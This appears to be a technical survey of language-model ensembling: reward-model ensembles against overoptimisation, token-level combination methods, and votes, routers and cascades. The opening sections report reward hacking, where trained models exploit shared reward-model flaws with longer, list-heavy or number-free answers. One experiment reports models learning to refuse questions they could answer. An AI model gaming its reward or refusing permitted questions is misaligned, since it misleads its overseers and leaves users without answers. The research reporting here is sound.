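Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, training makes the answers longer. The scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

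An ensemble can help if only some of its reward models have the flaw. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. The first takes their mean and the second takes the lowest, which is the worst case. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, λ times the variance of the scores, from the mean. Here are three invented answers with λ set to 0.5:

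| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Fools four reward models | 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 | 6.6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Fools all five | 9, 9, 8, 9, 9 | 8.8 | 8 | 8.7 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools four members above the sound one, while the two cautious rules rank the sound one higher. All three rules give the highest score to the answer that fools all five members. The cautious rules would also mark down an excellent answer if four reward models correctly scored it high and the fifth mistakenly scored it low.

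Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. If r stands for the members' scores, the combined score is

−β log(average of e^(−r/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β at 1, the formula gives the second answer 2.6, close to the 2.7 in the table. With β at 0.5, the formula gives 1.8, but the variance rule gives −1.2, which is lower than any member's score. The variance estimate is also rough when there are few members, with a typical error of about 71% for five members if the scores follow a normal distribution.

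### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues needed a known standard of quality, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained groups of five much smaller reward models on its preferences, changing only the random seed. In some tests they mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among people.

In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the system kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with the average single reward model (not the best one), the ensembles improved the final result, as scored by the large model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing by the mean eventually made the answers worse, but the two cautious rules avoided this.

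When the language model was trained on the scores, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and combining them with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited the improvement. Four or five reward models were usually enough.

These reward models all started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether that mattered. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models for each task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more about answers that one of them had helped to select. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers.

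Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to select summaries of online posts, then used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the original model. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. With an ensemble of five, they won 87.3% of the time when the reward models shared pretraining and 90.0% when they were pretrained separately. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as the more cautious rules for combining them, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other rules.

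Some flaws remained even when the reward models were pretrained separately. An assistant trained on the ensemble's scores wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summarization models trained for quality came to write summaries twice as long, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones that left out numbers. The reward models all gave these changes higher scores, so combining the scores could not prevent them.

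### What more recent work adds

Averaging several reward models removes their independent errors but not the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same is true of a language model trained with such an ensemble. As the ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that the average reward model would produce, which still reflects the shared errors. The remaining effect of independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models, so halving it takes four times as many.

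Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal a bias they all share either. If five models all overrate an answer by three points, their scores match those that accurate models would give an answer that really was three points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart. Detecting the bias takes outside evidence, such as a program's test results. Choosing from more candidate answers also makes the problem worse. The paper's upper limit on how far the selected answer's score can exceed its true quality grows in proportion to √(log K), where K is the number of candidates, so going from 10 to 1,000 raises it by 73%.

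A recent experiment by Yue and Vance shows how shared errors can affect training. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with language-model judges providing the reward. Under lenient judges, the models learned to answer everything, so the researchers made the judges stricter. The strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire.

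A majority vote of five judges had the same problem, rejecting ten or eleven of the twelve right answers about former states in the training questions. After training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Strictness explains only part of this. When an answer key with random rejections made the models say "I don't know" equally often overall, they refused to name 19% and 50% of these capitals.

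A different kind of ensemble worked better. Yue and Vance sampled answers repeatedly from each untrained model and rewarded the model in training for giving the most common one. This method needed no judges or marked answers. The models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals, and on new questions they did almost as well as models trained with an answer key. The method was tested only on short factual questions, where matching answers are easy to count.

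### The cost of several reward models

Pretraining each reward model separately gives the most variety, but five models take five full pretraining runs. Fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained model takes much less compute. Either way, all five must fit in memory and score every answer during training.

Ensembles of reward models need less computation when their members share most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested one model with three small output layers, each giving its own score. This shared model performed about as well as three separate reward models. It needed only one pass through the training data, while the separate models made three passes each, or nine in total. Hahami and colleagues describe another option, in which a statistical method applied to the last layer gives both a score and an estimate of its uncertainty in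 a single run. Neither option provides the separate pretraining that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Outages

Adding a spare model raises availability because the system then fails only if both models are down, whereas a vote that needs every member lowers it because the system fails if any one of them is down. If each model is available with probability a and outages are independent, a main model with one spare is available with probability 1 − (1 − a)², and a vote that needs all n members is available with probability aⁿ. The table assumes that each model is available 99.5% of the time.

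| System | Availability | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Main model and one spare | 99.9975% | 65 seconds |
| Vote that needs all three models | 98.5% | 10.7 hours |
| Vote that needs any two of three | 99.993% | 3.2 minutes |
| The same vote followed by a synthesiser | 99.49% | 3.7 hours |

Letting the vote go ahead with two answers removes nearly all of its downtime, but the vote needs a rule for when the two disagree. Adding a synthesiser creates downtime again, because every answer depends on it. The system can avoid this by returning the most common answer when the synthesiser is unavailable.

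One failure can make both models unavailable, for example if they run in the same data centre or the user's own network goes down. Suppose shared causes account for 0.1 percentage points of each model's 0.5% downtime. The main model and its spare are then down together for about 44 minutes a month, compared with 65 seconds if their outages were independent.

A spare model from a provider that charges per token costs almost nothing until the system needs it, whereas voting means paying for every model on every query. But the spare has to work with the system's prompts and output format, which someone should test before an outage. Because the spare is rarely used, it can be somewhat less accurate and do little harm. If the main model is right 92% of the time and the spare 85%, using the spare for 0.5% of queries lowers overall accuracy by 0.035 percentage points.

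A spare does not help when a provider replaces a model with a worse version, because the service still responds, so the system never switches. Voting offers some protection. If three independent models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If one model's accuracy drops to 60%, the majority is still right 91.8% of the time. Regular testing is a cheaper way to catch such a large drop. At one cent per call, 100 test questions a day cost $1, while two extra votes on each of 10,000 daily queries cost $200.

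## Can models be combined token by token without running all of them?

Voting requires finished answers that can match, so it doesn't work for most essays and explanations. Models can instead write one answer together by averaging their probabilities for each next token. This normally requires running every model for every token. But if the system samples its tokens at random, it can run just one randomly chosen model per token and get the same distribution of texts.

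### Averaging the next token

The first section showed how two models with equal weight choose each token together. The system can also use more models and give the better ones more weight. If model i gives a token y the probability pᵢ(y) and has the weight λᵢ, and the weights add up to one, the average is

λ₁p₁(y) + λ₂p₂(y) + … + λₙpₙ(y)

A model can't compute its probabilities for the next token until the system has chosen the current one. Each model runs once per token, so three models need 1,500 runs to write 500 tokens. Giving each model its own processor should cut the time to about that of a single model, but the processors have to exchange results after every token, and the faster ones wait for the slowest.

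The table shows the speeds that Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, in tokens per second on H100 graphics processors. The last column gives results for their own method, which picks one model at random for each token.

| Models | A single model | Average, one after another | Average, in parallel | One random model per token |
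|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small Qwen models | 63.7 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 58.3 |
| OpenChat and Nous-Hermes | 54.8 | 27.2 | 34.2 | 51.3 |
| The same two and OpenHermes | 54.7 | 17.4 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| OpenChat, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B | 54.4 | 17.2 | 31.6 | 46.2 |

Running the two Qwen models in parallel was barely faster than running them in turn. A single model took about 16 milliseconds per token and the parallel pair took about 29, so coordination nearly doubled the time. On the RTX 3090, an older processor with slower connections, running them in parallel was slower than running them in turn. These figures come from one program, and better engineering could probably speed up a parallel ensemble, since operators routinely split large models over several processors that exchange data many times per token.

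### One random model per token

In the method of Fu and colleagues, the system picks model i with probability λᵢ, and only that model runs and draws the next token. The proof that this is equivalent to drawing from the average takes one line:

probability of y = sum over i of (probability of picking model i) × (probability that model i draws y) = λ₁p₁(y) + … + λₙpₙ(y)

Suppose one model gives a token a probability of 60% and another gives it 80%. If the system picks one of the two at random, with equal probability, and samples from it, it returns the token 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70% of the time, the same as if it sampled from their average. This holds at every step, whatever the text so far, so complete texts have the same probabilities under both methods.

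The equivalence fails if the system always takes the most likely token. If the average gives a token 70%, an ordinary ensemble would return it every time, but sampling from a randomly chosen model would return it only 70% of the time. Taking the chosen model's most likely token doesn't solve the problem. In the leap-year example from the first section, one model gave "2" a probability of 0.55 and the other gave "3" a probability of 0.8. The average favours "3", but a system that picks a model at random and takes its most likely token would write "2" half the time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most likely token under the average still requires running every model.

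A temperature between zero and one also breaks the exact match between averaging the models' probabilities and picking one model at random. If all the remaining probability is on one other token, a temperature of 0.5 raises the averaged probability from 70% to 84.5%. Applying the same temperature to each model separately and then picking one at random gives 81.7%. Fu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which preserves the match.

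A model normally stores its computations for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat them. When a system switches between models and model A writes four tokens in a row, model B has nothing stored for those tokens. Updating B after each token would lose most of the time saved by not running every model, so the system waits until it next picks B, which then reads all four tokens in one pass. This takes about as long as reading one token, because most of the time is spent loading the model's parameters from memory, and a single pass loads them only once.

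The method was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the models one after another and, judging by the figures in the table, about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the parallel ensemble. It was 6% to 16% slower than a single model.

The saving may be smaller on a busy server. Each model eventually processes nearly the whole text, so the total arithmetic hardly falls. If the server handles many requests together and picks a model separately for each one, it will have to run every model at almost every step. It could avoid this by picking one model for all requests at each step, which leaves the probabilities for each user unchanged. All the models must stay in memory either way.

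The random method and ordinary averaging differed in accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points in every test. Their advantage over the best single model was less consistent. In one setting, the random method with the two Qwen models scored 3.2 points higher than the best single model on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, but 1.1 points lower on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. Fu and colleagues searched for the best weights and reported the scores those weights achieved, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. The ensembles also considered only each model's five or ten most likely tokens. Leaving out unlikely tokens can itself improve accuracy, which would explain part of the gain if the single models had no such limit.

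The simplest way to route individual tokens is to pick a model at random for each one. A router that uses the text so far could choose better, but it would need to be trained.

### When models split words differently

Averaging is harder when models divide text into different tokens. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, give the example of the name "Sofia", which one model splits into "So" and the rest, while another has a single token for the whole name. If the ensemble chooses "So", the second model has to continue from a fragment it would not normally produce, and its next probabilities become unreliable. In their example, it continued with the stray character "Ã" and repeated it later. Picking one model at random for each token does not prevent this, because the next model may still have to continue from "So".

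How often two models split words into the same tokens depends on the pair. For the three main models that Yun and colleagues tested, each pair split only 40% to 60% of 5,000 common English words identically, while Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 did so for more than 99%.

Two earlier methods, GaC and UniTE, match tokens across vocabularies to average the models' probabilities. GaC merges the complete vocabularies, while UniTE matches only each model's most likely tokens, which takes less work. Neither makes it easier for a model to continue from an unfamiliar fragment. That difficulty hardly matters for short answers. When two models answered multiple-choice questions directly, UniTE scored 69.4%, slightly above the better model's 68.9%, but when they reasoned step by step first, it scored 73.4%, below the better model's 76.9%.

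Combining predictions for whole words avoids mismatches between models that split words into different tokens. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units*, let each model continue until it completes a word. One model might write "Llama" as "Lla" and "ma", another as "Ll" and "ama". If the first model gives "Lla" a probability of 0.5 and then "ma" 0.9, the whole word has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which the system can average with the second model's probability for the same word. The extra work is small because about 90% of common English words are already single tokens.

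Even with matching words, a third model did not always help. In three tests, Hao and colleagues compared an average of Qwen-2, Llama-3 and GLM-4 with the best pair among them. Adding the third model raised the score by 0.8 points in one test and lowered it by 0.2 and 0.7 in the others. When they instead left out, at each word, any model whose probabilities were far from the others', the combination beat the best pair by 0.6 to 1.9 points. On GSM8K, its accuracy ranged from 82.7% to 85.2% depending on how strict this filter was, compared with 82.3% for the best single model.

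### Averaging only where it is safe and useful

SAFE, the method that Yun and colleagues developed, averages at only a few positions. The best model acts as the drafter and the others as verifiers. They repeat a three-step cycle:

1. **Generate.** The drafter writes five tokens.
2. **Verify.** Each verifier splits the new text into its own tokens and reads it in one pass. The system then looks for the first position where averaging is both safe and necessary.
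3. **Ensemble.** The system averages the models' probabilities at that position and takes the most likely token. The drafter continues from there. If no position qualifies, all five tokens stay.

Averaging is safe at a position if the text before it ends at a token boundary for every model. Suppose the drafter generates "Incorrect" as "Inc", "orr" and "ect", and a verifier has one token for the whole word. The system can safely average at the start of the word or just after it, but not at "orr" or "ect".

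Averaging is unnecessary if the drafter's token would win anyway. It is certain to win if every verifier also ranks it first, or if its average probability is above one half, since no other token can then have more. SAFE therefore saves work when the system always takes the most likely token, a case the random method cannot handle.

Different ways of splitting a word into tokens can also divide its probability. Suppose the averaged probabilities are 0.25 for "So", 0.30 for "Sofia" and 0.35 for "Varna". "Varna" would win, although the two tokens that begin "Sofia" total 0.55. When no token has more than half the probability, SAFE can add the probability of longer tokens to that of the shorter token they start with. "So" would then have 0.55 and win.

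Yun and colleagues tested SAFE on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with InternLM3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The better model alone scored 74.8%. Averaging at every token with UniTE lowered this to 59.6%, and adding SAFE raised it to 77.6%, or 77.4% with the settings used for the main results. With those settings, the system averaged at fewer than 4% of tokens. The gain over the better model was about 14 problems, some of which could be luck. Across five benchmarks, the average gain was 1.3 points.

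Mismatched tokens may not explain all of the accuracy lost by averaging at every token. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 split almost every word the same way, yet combining them with UniTE gave 80.0% on GSM8K, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2 alone. SAFE recovered most of the loss but reached only 84.1%.

SAFE also depends on the models being about equally good. Yun and colleagues used GaC with SAFE to combine two models with 32 billion parameters. On a corrected version of MMLU, the pair scored 83.8% and the better model alone 84.5%. When the researchers left out nine subjects in which one model was far ahead, the pair scored 85.1%, almost the same as the better model. They did not test reasoning models.

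For answers of several hundred tokens, SAFE took about as long as a single model, while UniTE without SAFE was much slower. In SAFE, only the drafter writes token by token, and the verifiers save time by reading several tokens in one pass. Each model had its own RTX 3090, so running two models took twice the hardware.

Speculative decoding uses the same effect to speed up a single large model. A faster method, often a small model, drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. Earlier tests of this technique relied on research prototypes and unrealistically small batches of requests, according to *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own tests on vLLM, a program that many services use, checking the drafts took most of the running time, and the speed-up fell well short of the theoretical limit. Neither SAFE nor the random method has had a comparable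 test on a busy server, so their speed there is uncertain.

### Reducing the weight of suspicious tokens

Matching vocabularies can introduce errors. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble that had written "epineph" and needed to complete "epinephrine". The second model correctly favoured "rine", but the system matched this token to an "r" with a space before it, which broke the word.

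Their method, CORE, looks for tokens on which a model differs sharply from the average. One model is the main model, and the others are assistants whose tokens the system converts to the main model's vocabulary. If an assistant's probability for a token differs from the average by δ, CORE multiplies that probability by

e^(−δ/σ)

where σ is normally 0.5. Suppose the main model gives "r" without a space 0.5, while a matching error gives the assistant 0.9 for "r" with a space. The averages are 0.25 and 0.45, so the wrong token wins. For the assistant's token, δ is 0.45 and the multiplier is 0.41, which lowers its average to 0.18. The correct token now wins.

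The formula treats a justified disagreement the same way as a matching error. If the assistant had been right and the main model wrong, the formula would have removed the right answer given the same numbers. CORE also adjusts the weight of each model as a whole, giving more weight to models whose predictions are close to the average and concentrated on a few tokens.

Zeng and colleagues added CORE to four ways of matching vocabularies and tested them on six benchmarks. Adding CORE raised the scores of ensembles of the two best models by an average of 1.3 points, and those of the three best by 2.8. In the published scores, the ensembles beat the best single model in 11 of 48 tests without CORE and in 28 with it. None of the ensembles beat the best single model on MMLU.

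CORE was most useful when matching was poor. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the matches, the ordinary ensembles lost 4.25 points on average and those with CORE lost 0.38. CORE adds almost no computation, because it only adjusts probabilities that the models have already produced.

### Combining whole texts

Picking one model at random to write a whole answer is different from picking a new one for each token. If one model writes everything, the probability of each complete text is the average of the probabilities the models give it, so the expected accuracy is the average of the models' accuracies. With equal weights, two models that are right 90% and 70% of the time give 80%, and no choice of weights can exceed 90%. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any average over whole texts.

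Averaging token by token can avoid this limit on longer answers, because one model can continue what another began. The limit still applies when the answer is a single token drawn at random, because the two kinds of average are identical in that case.

Chan and colleagues tried to improve on the best member by looking for texts to which every member gives a high probability. One rule multiplies the members' probabilities and another takes the lowest. They illustrated multiplication by giving GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both physicists and authors. Multiplying at each token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

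For example, suppose that with either prompt, the first word is "a" with probability 0.6 and "Carl" with probability 0.4. After "a", the physicist prompt gives "scientist" a probability of 0.9 and "novelist" 0.1, and the author prompt gives the reverse. After "Carl", both prompts give "Sagan" a probability of 1.

| Text | Physicist prompt | Author prompt | Product | Share, whole texts | Share, token by token |
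|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a scientist" | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.032 | 14% | 35% |
| "a novelist" | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.032 | 14% | 35% |
| "Carl Sagan" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 71% | 31% |

The token-by-token method gives "a" a high probability because both prompts make it likely. It then rescales the next probabilities to add up to one, so the scores don't reflect how strongly the prompts disagree after "a". In the GPT-2 experiment, Chan and colleagues compared both methods' scores with the probabilities from a prompt that asked directly for a favourite "physicist and author". The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-text scores and only 0.09 for the token-by-token scores.

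Calculating the whole-text shares exactly would mean adding up the products for every possible text, of which there are infinitely many. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates them with a limited number of partial texts, called particles:

1. The system starts, for example, ten particles and extends each by one token, using the token-by-token probabilities.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the total that the rescaling would otherwise hide. In the example, the second word multiplies the weight by 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after "a" and by 1 after "Carl".
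3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops some of the light ones.
4. It repeats these steps until every text is complete.

About seven of the ten particles would start with "a" and three with "Carl". After the second word, the two groups' total weights would be in the ratio 1.26 to 3, so "Carl Sagan" would get about 70%, close to the exact 71%. More particles bring the estimate closer to the true shares.

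If the models use different tokens, the method can work with bytes instead, the units computers use to store characters. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways a model could split the same text into tokens. This avoids the "Sofia" problem but takes many more steps per word.

### Gains and running time of the whole-text method

Chan and colleagues tested pairs of prompts on three models, using ten particles. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, over the better prompt in each pair when the system took the lower probability.

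| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | +6.1 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Writing database queries | +5.5 | +1.9 | −0.6 |
| Writing data in a required format | +3.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +2.9 | −5.7 | +13.0 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | −1.1 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The ensemble won 9 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gain, for Phi-4 on GSM8K, is misleading because the model's two prompts scored only 15.4% and 5.3%, and better prompting might have gained far more. Each task had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could change with another set.

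Part of the benefit came from the choice of rule. On word sorting with Phi-4, taking the lowest probability scored 26.6% token by token and 29.0% with sequential Monte Carlo, compared with 26.2% for the better prompt. The token-by-token score was uncertain by 3.6 points either way, so it is unclear how much sequential Monte Carlo added. Combining pairs of different models also improved results on some tasks.

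These scores measure how likely one random answer is to be right. Running ten particles under two prompts takes roughly as much processing as generating 20 ordinary answers. Chan and colleagues did not compare their method with a vote among 20 samples from the better prompt (self-consistency), which might do as well on tasks such as word sorting, where answers are easy to match.

The method was also slow. On the formatting task, a single model took about 0.3 seconds per answer and an ordinary token-by-token ensemble took about 2 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.6 to 4.9 seconds with ten particles and 20 to 26 seconds with 75. When it worked with bytes, it took 76 to 155 seconds with ten particles, hundreds of times as long as a single model. Most mixed pools would have to work with bytes. The particles can run in parallel, so more hardware would reduce the time.

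### Access to the probabilities

Most of these methods (GaC, UniTE, SAFE, CORE, the whole-word method and sequential Monte Carlo) need each model's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which commercial services may withhold or provide for only a few tokens. Zeng and colleagues say this prevents CORE from using closed services, and Hao and colleagues had to load every model on their own hardware. Votes and synthesisers need only the finished text, so they work with any service.

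The models must also write in the same order. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now* (2026) points out that diffusion language models can fill in an answer's words in different orders, so two of them may have no shared next token to average.

Picking a random model for each token is the exception, since in principle it needs only the token that the chosen model draws. A commercial service would have to let users continue a partly written answer, with a separate call for each token. A 500-token answer would take 500 calls, and each would have to process the prompt and the text so far. At the prices and lengths from the cost section, this would cost about $1.57 without caching, instead of one cent.

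## When does a vote among different models beat the best one?

In recent tests, votes among different models usually lost to the best model in the pool, and the few that won did so by about a point.

### Exam questions

As the first section described, Nananukul and Kejriwal found that a vote of twelve medical models did no better than the best one alone (88.0% against 88.3%), at ten times the cost. The models' accuracy varied widely, and the weakest answered only about 65% of the questions correctly, judging by its scores on the four tests. A vote of the six smaller models scored 85.1%, against 86.8% for the best of the six, and no smaller committee drawn from them beat that model either.

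Only committees of stronger models produced gains. The best committee of four gained 1.1 points but cost 3.1 times as much as the best single model. A committee drawn only from the six larger models did equally well. On the US licensing questions, those six were within 5.9 points of one another in accuracy, while the smaller models ranged from 67.5% to 94.0%.

Even the 1.1-point gain is doubtful, partly because Nananukul and Kejriwal chose the committee with hindsight. The gain also amounts to only about 34 questions. The four leading models disagreed on 445 questions, and an audit by a newer model found that 60 of the official answers to these were wrong, outdated or ambiguous. On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve models were marked wrong on, at least eight gave the same answer.

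*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* covers more ground, with 38 models and ten benchmarks. It tests whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. To compare two models, it takes their replies to 100 open-ended prompts and compresses them, first separately and then joined together. Replies that share patterns take up little extra space when joined. The distance between two replies is

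(joint size − smaller size) / larger size

If two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. The study then shuffles each reply to estimate how much of the distance comes from length and choice of characters, and removes that part. On all ten benchmarks, models whose writing differed more were less likely to share wrong answers, even after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22.

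The 38 models can form 501,942 groups of five. The study compared the 200 groups whose members wrote most differently with random groups of similar accuracy. The figures are per 100 questions, with those for the random groups in brackets.

| Rule for giving an answer | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 78.1 (76.8) | 14.6 (15.7) | 7.3 (7.5) |
| At least three of five agree | 72.4 (71.6) | 11.4 (12.7) | 16.1 (15.7) |
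| At least four agree | 50.7 (51.8) | 5.0 (5.7) | 44.3 (42.5) |
| All five agree | 28.0 (28.2) | 1.4 (1.9) | 70.6 (70.0) |

Choosing members for variety added 1.2 right answers per 100 under the first rule and required no marked questions. But the best members still did better, averaging 84.7 right answers, as given in the first section. If the vote had got all 7.3 of its unanswered questions right, it would have reached 85.4, less than a point above them.

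Agreement can still help a user decide which answers to trust. When all five models agreed, they were right about 95% of the time. Agreement is less reliable on very hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, at least three of the five models agreed on a wrong answer for 42.7% of questions and on the right answer for only 11.2%.

### Merging two lists of copied code

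Combining rankings can work better than voting on single answers. In *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*, Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) searched for clones, pieces of code that programmers have copied and perhaps altered. They used nine small models that turn each function into a list of numbers and rank pairs of functions by similarity. Each ensemble merged the rankings of two models.

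One study tested all 36 pairs of its models with twelve ways of merging their outputs. On two small collections of company code, the ensembles found 53.2% and 54.8% of the known clones on average, while the better member of each pair found 58.1% and 58.3%. On BigCloneBench, a much larger collection, the ensembles did slightly better than the better member, at 70.0% to 69.1%.

Chochlov and colleagues suggest that a large collection gives the models more room to complement each other. But the comparison is uneven, because on BigCloneBench they tested only the three pairs that had done best on the small collections and left out the worst merging methods. Even on the small collections, the strongest of those pairs had come within 0.6 points of its better member. Some of the apparent effect of size therefore probably comes from leaving out weak ensembles.

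The largest gain came on private company code, where an engineer checked the top 1,390 candidates from each system. The best single model's list contained 552 real clones, or 39.7%. Merging it with the list from a much weaker model, which was only 15.3% correct, raised this to 46.9%, or about 652 clones. The weaker model can help because the merged ranking adds the two models' scores, which moves pairs that both score highly above false matches that only one scores highly.

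This was the best of the twelve merging methods on that code, so a user choosing in advance should expect less. The scores also have to be put on a common scale before they are merged. When Chochlov and colleagues averaged the raw scores of the same two models, only 11.4% of the candidates were real clones. On BigCloneBench, running two models one after the other took about three hours, compared with one and a half for a single model.

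### Questions that defeat every model

A vote cannot choose the right answer if none of the models gives it. Chen measured how often all the models are wrong (the all-wrong rate, β) in a study of up to 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table adds the medical study for comparison. The intervals shown are 95% confidence intervals for β.

| Questions | Models | Missed by all | β | Interval | Best model | Oracle gain |
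|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% | 83.6% | 11.2 points |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% | – | – |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% | 82.5% | 9.6 points |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% | 84.6% | 15.4 points |
| Medicine, multiple choice | 12 | 107 of 3,076 | 3.5% | 2.9–4.2% | 88.3% | 8.2 points |

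Except in the medical study, each rate is based on very few questions. Two more failures in programming would have raised β from 7.9% to 11.1%. The rates are also specific to the models pooled and the settings used. Chen left out models built purely for long reasoning. On another set of 500 competition problems, mentioned in the first section, a single model solved 96.1%, which is above the 94.8% ceiling for all 67 models here.

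Unlike the other results, the programming result rules out faulty answer keys as the reason every model failed on some problems. Chen kept only problems for which a known correct program passed the tests, so the five that no model solved do have solutions.

The zero for science is harder to interpret because lucky guesses inflate oracle scores on multiple-choice tests. With four options, 52 models guessing independently would all miss a given question about once in three million tries. The oracle gain of 15.4 points includes such guesses, and no vote or router can pick them out reliably.

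### Removing the answer choices

To see how much the multiple-choice options mattered, Chen gave 18 models the same science questions without them. A panel of five language models marked the answers, and no judge marked its own. All 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, so β, the share of questions that every model fails, rose from near zero to 12.7%, with an interval of 6.2% to 22.0%. Among the 11 models that answered both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% and the best model's from 91% to 77%.

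The format explains only part of the rise in β, because 18 models are more likely than 52 to all fail on the same question. β also depends on the marking, and was 24.1% when an answer counted as correct only if every judge approved it, but 3.8% when one judge's approval was enough. No human checked the verdicts. The results exclude 51 of the 130 questions because at least one model gave no usable answer. These questions were harder than average, so the full set might have shown more joint failures.

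The medical study supports this. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 of their questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They didn't test a vote on the written answers. A buyer whose users ask open questions should therefore be wary of ensemble results from multiple-choice tests, which overstate how well both the members and the oracle would do in use.

### Votes, routers and a cascade in one pool

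Chen also tested ways of combining 15 of the models. He took an unweighted majority vote in each of the 455 possible groups of three. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best model. On an easier mixture of subjects, it scored 2 points below. Two weak models often outvoted a strong one. Groups with less correlated errors seemed to lose less, but the difference could be due to chance.

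The mixed vote did better when the members were closer in quality. Chen picked six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared a vote among three of them with a vote among three answers from the best one. The mixed vote was more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and by 1.0 to 5.0 points in each of 60 random divisions of the data, though these divisions reuse the same questions and so aren't 60 separate tests. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and could be due to chance.

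Routers gained almost nothing. On the easier mixture, an oracle would have added 4.4 points to the best model's score. A simple router based on the words in each question scored 90.6% on new questions, against 90.1% for always using the best model. A more elaborate router that predicted each model's chance of success did slightly worse than the best model, and one trained to pick the best model for each question directly scored more than 4.4 points below it. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of every model's strengths and let it choose, it sent every question to the best model.

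Chen concludes that a question's wording is little help in predicting which model will be right when the strong models disagree. That may be true of this pool, but the test had only 480 questions and one model that was hard to beat. He had not stored the questions for the larger pool, so he couldn't train a router for that pool.

The cascade had a better signal because it could use a first model's answers to decide whether to call a second. GPT-5-nano, a cheap model, answered each question five times, and its most common answer was right 74.8% of the time. If the five answers disagreed by more than a set threshold, the question went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was right 92.1% of the time. On questions Chen had not used to set the threshold, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than sending the same number of questions to Opus at random.

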